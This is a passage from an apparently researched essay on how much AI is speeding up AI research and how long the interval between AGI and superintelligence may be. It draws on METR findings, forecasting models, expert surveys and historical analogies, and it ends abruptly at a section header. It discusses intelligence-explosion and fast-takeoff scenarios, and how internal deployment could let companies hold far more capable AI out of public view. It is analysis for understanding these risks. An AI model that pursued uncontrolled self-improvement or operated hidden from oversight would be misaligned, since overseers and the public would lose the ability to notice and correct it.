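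The most damaging alternative explanation does not involve AI assistance. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have contributed. OpenAI introduced reasoning models around that time. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The research group Epoch AI found an acceleration around then on three of four measures. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in training. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration in 2024 but did in late 2025, which nostalgebraist attributes to Anthropic getting the same boost a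 year later.

This explanation fits the public data well, as well as METR's own view that AI was not the main cause at first. If it is right, each company gets one doubling and then continues at a steady pace. METR would have to reply that AI is keeping progress fast now, and the evidence for that is mostly redacted. Outsiders can reasonably accept that Anthropic sped up but remain unsure why.

### Why faster work does not mean equally fast research

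AI can make some parts of research ten times faster without speeding up the whole process by as much. In a hypothetical project, a researcher spends 50 working days testing one idea. AI then makes the coding ten times as fast and the analysis five times as fast, but the researcher still has to choose what to test, and the training runs take just as long.

| Stage | Days without AI | Days with AI |
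|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | 5 | 5 |
| Writing the code | 20 | 2 |
| Running the experiments | 15 | 15 |
| Analysing the results | 10 | 2 |
| **Whole project** | **50** | **24** |

The project goes about 2.1 times as fast, and experiments now take more than 60% of the time, up from 30%. If coding became a hundred times faster instead of ten, the project would take 22.2 days, and the speed-up would rise only to about 2.3. The researcher could get more results per month by starting several projects at once, but only if the company had the chips to run all the experiments. An idea that depends on the previous result would still have to wait.

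In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the overall speed-up to how much AI must be helping researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. If computing power grows at rate c and algorithmic efficiency at rate s, effective compute grows at rate c + s. To double that rate while c stays the same, s has to rise to c + 2s, or 2 + c/s times its old value. If computing power used to contribute half as much as algorithms, algorithmic progress must be 2.5 times as fast. If the two contributed equally, it must be three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for doubt about how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI.

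Algorithms in turn come from labour and experiments. Cotra assumes, as economists often do for a simple case, that output rises with the square root of each:

progress in algorithms = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so the help they get has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates today's labour speed-up at perhaps ten times, with wide uncertainty. That would mean every researcher did everything ten times as fast, including thinking, reading and typing, which would help far more than having ten times as many colleagues.

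The number depends heavily on the square root. In the 50-day project, the stages are strictly sequential and experiments always take 15 days. To triple the project's speed, AI would have to finish the other stages in less than two days instead of 35, which is 21 times as fast. No amount of labour could make the project more than 3.3 times as fast. Cotra's formula has no such ceiling, because more labour can always partly make up for scarce experiments. Real laboratories probably fall between the two. If they are closer to the sequential project, fully automating the human work would speed progress up much less than the formula predicts, and the interval after AGI would be longer.

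Choosing better experiments would speed up research in either version. Suppose AI chose them so well that researchers needed only half as much computing power to learn the same amount. In Cotra's formula, this equals doubling the computing power, which makes progress in algorithms about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two) with no extra labour. Tripling the rate of progress would then take 4.5 times the original labour instead of nine times. In the 50-day project, halving the time spent on experiments would cut the total from 24 days to 16.5, making the project about three times as fast as it was originally.

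### What staff report and what trials can test

Informal reports from Anthropic's staff give a figure of about twelve times, surprisingly close to Cotra's. Other self-reports are much lower. In METR's (2026) survey of AI use, respondents reported a median change of three times in their speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. The two can differ because people may use faster tools to produce more work that nobody needs, such as extra charts. Respondents estimated the change in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR sees tentative reasons to doubt even these figures.

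Some of the disagreement is over what a claimed speedup means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a demanding definition of a fourfold gain. The company would have to be equally happy with its current AI or with no AI and technical staff who worked four hours for every hour that passed, including in meetings. The piece calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were helping that much. Cotra's tenfold estimate uses the same kind of definition for later models, so the two positions are hard to reconcile unless the help grew quickly.

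Code output is also an inconclusive measure of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, in an entry in METR's *Notes*, argues that on standard economic assumptions an eightfold rise in code still implies that coding agents alone more than doubled what individual researchers achieve. The same collection also reports that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in a well-known benchmark, which is a reason for caution about quality.

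A randomised trial would be the best way to measure how much AI helps people, because it compares the same kind of work with and without AI. METR ran one in 2025 and found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. It began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the results are unreliable. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI. Those who gained most from AI were the most likely to refuse, so the trial probably underestimates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. It also could not properly measure the time spent by developers who ran several agents at once.

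So the best method stopped working at about the time the effect became large. Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only individual tasks, not the effect of reorganising a whole company around AI or the time that company then spends waiting for experiments.

### Which research tasks OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) uses data on the work that the company's researchers give to AI agents. It estimates that, of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March.

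The average combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at complex inference code, the software that runs finished models for users. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks AI cannot do limit the speed-up, so the 25% success rate may matter more to the pace of research than the 79%.

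In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at their tasks, and the company left out unclear cases. In the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. The agents wrote and debugged code, watched training runs and answered technical questions. One team had stopped holding its help sessions for researchers. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

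OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since the company's records began in January 2025. Part of the increase must come from new chips, since OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, as the experiments do in the 50-day project.

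These data have the advantage over benchmarks of coming from real work, but researchers choose which tasks to give agents. If they hand over only tasks they expect agents to finish, the success rate overstates what agents can do. The success rate can also understate improvement if researchers give better agents harder or vaguer tasks of the same length. The sizes of these effects are unknown.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue against predictions that rely on benchmarks. It compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside each company with the length that test scores imply for the same models. The test-based length was 33 times the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. At OpenAI's ratio, a model whose test scores imply that it can handle a 33-hour task can reliably handle about one hour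 of actual research work.

Evidence that AI performs worse on real work than on tests weakens any prediction of AGI's date based only on a benchmark trend. It is less informative about how soon superintelligence would follow. If performance on real work lags behind test scores, AGI would arrive later than the tests suggest, but by then AI would be further ahead on everything the tests measure, so the remaining distance to superintelligence could be shorter.

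### The record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss depends much less, if at all, on someone's choice of tasks than most of the measurements so far. It measures how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Researchers often express it as perplexity. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among five equally likely options.

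*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents OpenAI's record of its models' progress at prediction, which had not been published before. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues that modern AI methods mostly draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that the pace of progress at prediction is key to understanding AI as a whole.

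Cotra and Denain (2026) at METR fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14% a year. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as companies add computing power and data, would have predicted a slowdown.

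The change looks much larger than anything METR found at Anthropic, but it may reflect a backlog of improvements that OpenAI applied all at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years' worth of improvements together, using computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model known as Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from about March 2026, very close to where the line bends. If gw is right, the slope should flatten once the backlog has cleared. If it is still as steep in late 2027, gw's explanation will be hard to defend.

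Loss also leaves out a large part of how companies now improve their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. If the two scales were comparable, that gap would be about nine months of progress at Anthropic's current rate of 29 points a year.

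The mismatch also occurs in the other direction, as in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend but neither the Epoch index nor MCI, an index that METR uses, did. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that the gap might arise because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output. This is a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed note.

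Nobody yet knows how far loss would have to fall to take a model from human level to far beyond it, so we can't convert a speedup in reducing loss into an estimate of how quickly superintelligence would follow AGI. If loss fell seven times faster, ability might improve seven times faster or hardly any faster.

### Why strong models are getting harder to measure

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do tasks that a model completes successfully 50% of the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's day of work. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, they are cleaner than most real work, and the model is compared with someone new to the job.

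The time-horizon measure worked best when models failed a good share of the tasks. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for a model two and a half months older. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the new model's horizon could have been anywhere from barely longer than the older model's to about thirteen times as long. The interval was so wide because the model passed nearly every task, so the result depended on a handful of the hardest ones.

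Longer tasks would help, but they take a lot of work to prepare. When METR (2026) expanded its collection in January, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Timing five people on each of thirty month-long tasks would take more than twelve years of skilled work, and models might be able to pass all the tasks before the timing was finished.

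Equal steps on the scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that thirty-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The real pace of improvement can therefore change even when the line on METR's chart stays straight.

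*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update of 20 November, addressed these problems by adding tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others with no single right answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

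Reinforcement learning helps explain the pattern. It works well when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and less well when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with a choice of research direction. Skills that a computer can check are also easy to test, so automatic tests tend to cover what AI is already learning fastest, and evaluators have to rely on people to judge the rest.

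Human graders can do that job while they are better than the models. METR's staff could dismiss the AI-designed evaluations because they know how to build good ones. They could still recognise good evaluations from a model somewhat better than they are, perhaps after using them for a few weeks. If the model were far better, they might need months to find out whether a strange-looking design was brilliant or worthless, and in a fast transition a newer model would have replaced that one by then.

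## Expert forecasts and the record of earlier technologies

Most estimates of the time between AGI and superintelligence come from asking experts to guess, because measurements inside companies show only how fast research is moving today.

### Surveys that asked about the interval

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. Respondents imagined a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They then estimated how likely it was that machines far better than every human in most professions would follow within two years and within thirty. The median estimates were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty.

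The answers depended heavily on who was replying. Attendees of two AGI conferences gave medians of 15% and 90%, while researchers from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors gave 5% and 50%. The conference attendees were also much more likely to reply (65% did, against 29% of the most-cited authors) and made up 72 of the 170 respondents. The overall median therefore leans towards the views of people committed to building AGI, who had met at events that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted.

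The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers similar questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the median answers for all three years.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of human-level AI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
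| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

According to the argument in the last row, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years once AI does nearly all research and development. Researchers gave that roughly even odds. Yet *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first of the surveys, summed up explosive progress soon after human-level AI as "possible but improbable".

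The steadiness of these answers is a reason to distrust them. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, yet the two-year figure stayed at 10%. Müller and Bostrom also found 10%, although they asked about a much less capable machine, which only had to match typical people in most professions. AI Impacts asked about machines that outperform people at every task, from which superintelligence should be a shorter step. Respondents may have felt that two years was very soon and chose 10% to express that it was unlikely but possible.

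Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also warns that expertise in AI brings no special skill at forecasting, and that the wording of questions strongly affects the answers. In a related study, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

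*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would go from assisting developers to doing the development itself, but disagreed about what would happen after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. This may be because company staff know something that academics don't, or because people who expect an explosion are more likely to join those companies, and interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

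### The interval on forecasting platforms

Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus have estimated how many months will pass between weak AGI and superintelligence, and they can revise their answers at any time (casens, 2021, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*). The median estimate fell from 42.2 months in late 2024 (283 forecasters) to 29.9 months in mid-2025, then rose to 32.6 months in late October 2025 (332 forecasters).

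The uncertainty around the median is very large. The middle half of the October forecast ran from about nine and a half months to more than eleven years, and the mid-2025 version included a 12% chance of more than fifty years. A related question from Barnett (2020), *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, covers a superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions. Its median was shorter, at 22.4 months.

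These questions measure the interval from "weak" AGI, which Metaculus defines by criteria easier to meet than most definitions of AGI. At the time, forecasters expected weak AGI in September 2027. The same forecast implies an interval shorter than 32.6 months if it is measured from a stricter definition of AGI. Forecasters also have little incentive to be accurate, because Metaculus doesn't plan to settle the main question until 2200. Its users have a good record on short-term questions, but Sarma and colleagues caution that this record may not carry over to unprecedented events.

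A market on Manifold, *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?*, covered a faster version, in which superintelligence arrives and transforms society within six months of AGI. In early 2026 about twenty traders gave this a 20% chance of happening before 2030 and an 84% chance of happening later or never, which add up to 104%.

### From METR's finding to a forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts with some of the shortest timelines and updates them several times a year. Its members wrote the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later.

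Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their dates forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. An SAR exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

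They start from the estimate that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. This figure follows from METR's estimate that the pace has doubled and its guess that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. If Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, then AI multiplied its pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or 1.67. Applying the 80% share on a logarithmic scale instead gives 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74. Both methods give about 1.7, but the result depends on a guess about AI's share and is subject to all of METR's uncertainty about the doubling.

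Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to turn the present pace into a date for an SAR.

| Method | What continues | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | The recent rate of improvement | July or September 2027 |
| Automation of Anthropic's research tasks | The recent trend | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per point on the Epoch index | The rise in what each point adds | July or December 2027 |
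| Staff reports of how much AI helps | Exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, filtered for a 1.7-fold speed-up | Automation that speeds up further progress | February 2027 |

The simple methods extend a recent trend and ignore the speed-up from further automation. The full model includes that feedback, so it can also project progress after an SAR arrives. It simulates many histories, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. Lifland and colleagues kept only the histories in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In the typical remaining history, AI already matches a median human researcher's research taste, which is one reason the filtered date is so early. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because this removed many of the histories with the steepest growth.

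The filter discards nearly all of the model's histories. In August, even with Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three forecasters', the model gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. Events that unlikely do sometimes happen, but the model or the 1.7 figure could also be wrong. If the model is wrong, the histories that pass the filter are a poor guide to what comes next.

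A hypothetical calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the true speed-up initially had a 4% chance of being at least 1.7. If METR was three times as likely to report what it did when the speed-up was that large as when it was smaller, the chance would rise only to 11%. If METR was ten times as likely, it would rise to 29%. Filtering for 1.7 treats the figure as certain. Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why their model had missed, so the simple extrapolations deserve more weight than the February date. The extrapolations still point mostly to 2027, but they also assume that recent trends are real and will last.

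### How far the dates have moved

The group's earlier forecasts mostly concerned an easier milestone, the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. New models had done better than expected on METR's time-horizon tests, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the score he thought the milestone required.

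*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median as of August as November 2027, Halstead's as January 2029 and Lifland's as January 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Three months later, Lifland expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), the harder milestone, in 2027.

The August update includes a simple formula that subtracts 1 from the factor by which AI speeds up coding and assumes that the remainder keeps doubling at a fixed rate. Kokotajlo's inputs were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Nobody has measured the present speed-up or the doubling time well, and changing either one moves the date. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, which Anthropic's staff surveys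 suggest, the date becomes November 2027. With a present speed-up of only 1.04, which Kokotajlo regarded as roughly a lower bound, it becomes spring 2030.

All these dates are for the start of rapid progress, and they give little indication of how long it would last. *AI 2027* had superintelligence arriving within a year of full coding automation. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August the group changed its model so that software improvements take effect only after a company has trained a new system with them. This delay made very fast takeoffs less likely, and Ord emphasises generation time for the same reason.

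The November forecasts imply a short gap in many cases. If an SAR and AI that can do all white-collar work both arrive in 2027, they will be less than a year apart. The group defines the second kind of AI as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it would meet the strictest definitions of AGI, and some people would already call it superintelligence.

### Christiano's and Patel's revisions

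Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He was speaking as a private citizen, and he used "superintelligence" to mean AI much better than humans at almost everything. He also doubted that companies' risk assessment and governance were mature enough for them to notice when things were starting to go wrong.

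Unless today's systems already count as AGI, Christiano gives about a one in three chance to an outcome in which superintelligence follows AGI in less than a year, because the twelve months in his forecast must also cover the remaining progress to AGI. That is far above the 10% chance that surveyed researchers gave to superintelligence within two years, even though they were told to assume that human-level AI already existed. Christiano argued in 2018 that takeoff would be gradual and visible in the economy. The two positions are compatible because gradual progress can still be quick, but outsiders would have little time to notice it if the faster outcome occurred.

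Patel changed his own forecast nearly as much. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. In November, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) put it at 2030 or before, possibly as early as 2027. Patel's threshold is AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. DeepMind's definition of superintelligence requires more than that, so his date may differ from more cautious ones partly because he defines the term differently.

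Patel's argument rests on AI's progress in mathematics. In about three years, AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, in 88 hours. It solved the problem by persisting and by connecting ideas from different fields. Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI companies don't need it to do either. They want a training method that works, whether or not anyone can explain why, and trying thousands of well-defined ideas is a good way to find one.

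The comparison is imperfect because a computer can often check a proof quickly, while testing a training method may require a long and expensive run. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel concedes that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness at work. His forecast depends on automated research fixing this problem soon after the research begins.

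### Why sceptics expect longer

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of a software-only intelligence explosion within three years at 10–20%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he accepts that AI will speed up research but doubts that a company with a fixed stock of chips and data could increase what it gets out of them by many factors of ten before the gains run out. His median forecast for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo, who took part in the same discussion, puts the chance of the explosion above 50%. They agreed that even Erdil's estimate is high enough that governments need a plan.

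In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argued that real research is harder than benchmarks and that each step of progress takes more resources than the last. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the loop would need to be less than twice as strong. Naam also wrote that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report six weeks later weakened that claim, though a one-off doubling wouldn't be runaway acceleration.

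Nathan Lambert, in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), is suspicious of the setting these forecasts come from. Staff at the leading companies were already anxious about AI a year earlier, and Lambert thinks the competitive culture around them amplifies any concern. Lambert also recalls that the main dangers people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on the forecast dates. These are fair reasons to be cautious about the forecasters, but they can't show whether the current forecasts are right.

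Some people who take a fast transition seriously also think the November revisions went too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He also asks why anyone needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

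His question points to a problem with counting how many experts agree, because their evidence overlaps. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single influence on their update. Patel cites it near the start of his essay, which he worked on with Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that Christiano's interview with Patel added to his own reasons for expecting shorter timelines. These people have other evidence too, but if METR's doubling turned out to be a rise of 1.3 times, several of them would have to move their forecasts later. Even apart from the redactions, the evidence they share comes from an interested party. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) points out that Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, gained from appearing to accelerate.

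### How rarely technologies jump

Besides asking experts, forecasters can look at how other technologies have progressed. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain. If a machine's performance had been rising by 10 points a year and one advance added 50, that would be a five-year jump. Chess programs made a jump of slightly more than five years in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare across all technologies, and AI Impacts had confirmed only about five.

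AGI might be an exception. Humans achieve vastly more than other apes, though they split from them recently in evolutionary terms, so a small change in design might bring a huge gain in ability. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for the things humans now excel at, such as science. Engineers aim for those abilities directly, so they would probably build many slightly worse versions first.

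AI Impacts was also unconvinced by the argument from self-improvement, because feedback loops are common and very few move fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else. It said quantitative models pointing to very fast growth could change its view. Several quantitative models now exist, and their results disagree. About half of Tadepalli's simulations produced an intelligence explosion.

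An intelligence explosion might not break the historical pattern, because each step in a feedback loop is only a little quicker than the one before. AI Impacts would not strictly count the explosion as a jump, though it could look like one to outsiders. The record of past technologies is good evidence against one invention turning a sub-human system into a superintelligence overnight, but much weaker evidence against ten years of progress happening in many steps over a single year. If Anthropic's reported doubling lasted a year, the company would be only one year ahead of its old trend.

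### How long chess and Go took

Programs first played full games of chess in the 1950s, but played badly. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so going from weak play to the top of the human range took about four decades. Moving past that range was much quicker, and in 2006 a program running on an ordinary personal computer beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. By October 2017, a DeepMind successor had beaten that version 100 games to none.

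AISafety.info uses chess and Go to argue that human ability may occupy only a small part of the possible range, so AI would pass through it quickly. Chess supports this only near the top of the human range. The gap between a beginner and a champion is very large, and programs took decades to cross it.

A steady trend can fit both this record, which seems to favour a short interval, and the rarity of jumps, which seems to favour a long one. Suppose chess programs gain 50 points a year on the Elo scale, where a beginner has 1,000 points and the champion 2,800. They need 36 years to get from beginner to champion. Eight years later they are 400 points ahead of the champion and score about ten game points for every one the champion scores. Progress never jumps, but the programs go from matching the best human to being far better in less than a quarter of the time they took to catch up. The length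 of that second period depends on the yearly gain and on how far ahead counts as "far better".

AI didn't run the research behind Deep Blue or AlphaGo, so an interval of a few years doesn't require recursive self-improvement. But games are unusually favourable to AI, because a program can play millions of them against itself and the result of each is clear at once. Superintelligence has to be far ahead of humans in nearly every field, including those where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. If AI reaches human level last in those fields because it improves slowly there, it may also pull ahead slowly. A general system could then take much longer than a Go program to get from human level to far beyond it. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar view, in which bottlenecks could delay superintelligence until a decade or more after AI fully automates research.

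### Forecasters have been wrong in both directions

Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis which found that past forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the forecast, though it covers few forecasts. More recently, experts have often underestimated AI progress. In a 2025 panel, a quarter of the experts gave at most a 30% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave at least 81%. AI solved one about a year after the panel.

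Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public were among those who underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred. Company leaders predicted slightly faster progress than occurred, and what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

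*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) appears to reach the opposite verdict. In four of the five well-known predictions it had settled by September, the forecaster had expected too much too soon. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei expected it to write 90% of code, Sam Altman expected agents to join the workforce, and Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the Ledger picks the most widely publicized predictions. Three of the four misses also concerned work that AI would take over, which depends on employers and customers as well as on ability. Forecasters could easily have underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve while overestimating how quickly people would put them to use.

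The AI Futures Project's forecasts proved too fast on one measure and too slow on another within a single year. In February its members found that progress was running at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and by July the figure was about 75%. In November they calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Because the measures differ, progress did not necessarily jump between July and November, but anyone who had adjusted the group's forecasts for being too fast would have had to reverse the adjustment within months.

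Nobody has a track record of forecasting the interval, because no one has yet observed it from start to finish. Forecasts of when an SAR will arrive can be tested much sooner. The filtered model's median is February 2027, less than three months away. If no SAR has arrived by the end of that month, that will prove little, since the model gives about even odds of a later arrival. If none has arrived by the end of 2027, Lifland and colleagues will have missed by more than an error in a single input could easily explain.

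## What AI companies know before the public does

A company could build a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) without outsiders knowing, because only people inside the company know whether they would choose the AI over their best human team.

AI companies would also be the first to use AGI. They often give a new model to their own staff before customers get it, a practice called internal deployment. Staff use the model to write code, run experiments and analyse results for its successor. Meanwhile, colleagues test whether the model is safe to release and find enough chips to run it for customers. The public gets it weeks or months later, or never, and by then staff may already be using its successor.

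In a chart of how much code its staff produce, Anthropic marks separate dates for internal access to its model Claude Mythos Preview and for the model's public release. METR's assessment also dated each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this puts models the company never released on the same timeline as released ones.

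### How a six-month delay can hide a year of progress

Suppose a company releases every model six months after its staff start using it. At the old pace of research, staff are always six months of progress ahead of the public. If research goes twice as fast, the same delay hides a year's worth of progress at the old pace. At ten times the old pace, it hides five years' worth.

The public also sees the speed-up late. In this table, the pace of research doubles at month 0, and progress is measured in months of research at the old pace.

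| Months since the speed-up | Progress inside the company | Progress the public can see | Hidden lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 9 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 30 | 18 | 12 |

For the first six months after the speed-up, releases stay exactly on the old trend, because staff were already using those models before it began. An outsider plotting the releases sees steady progress while the lead of internal models over public ones doubles. Releases then improve faster, but outsiders need to see several before they can tell a new trend from one unusually good model. Something similar happened at Anthropic. Mowshowitz argues that only its unreleased models make the acceleration clear.

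A release delay also shortens the public's buffer period between AGI and superintelligence. If superintelligence followed AGI by twelve months and the company released AGI six months after building it, the public would have six months with AGI before superintelligence existed. If superintelligence followed after five months, the same delay would mean the company had superintelligence before anyone outside had used AGI.

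### How AI 2027 portrays the gap

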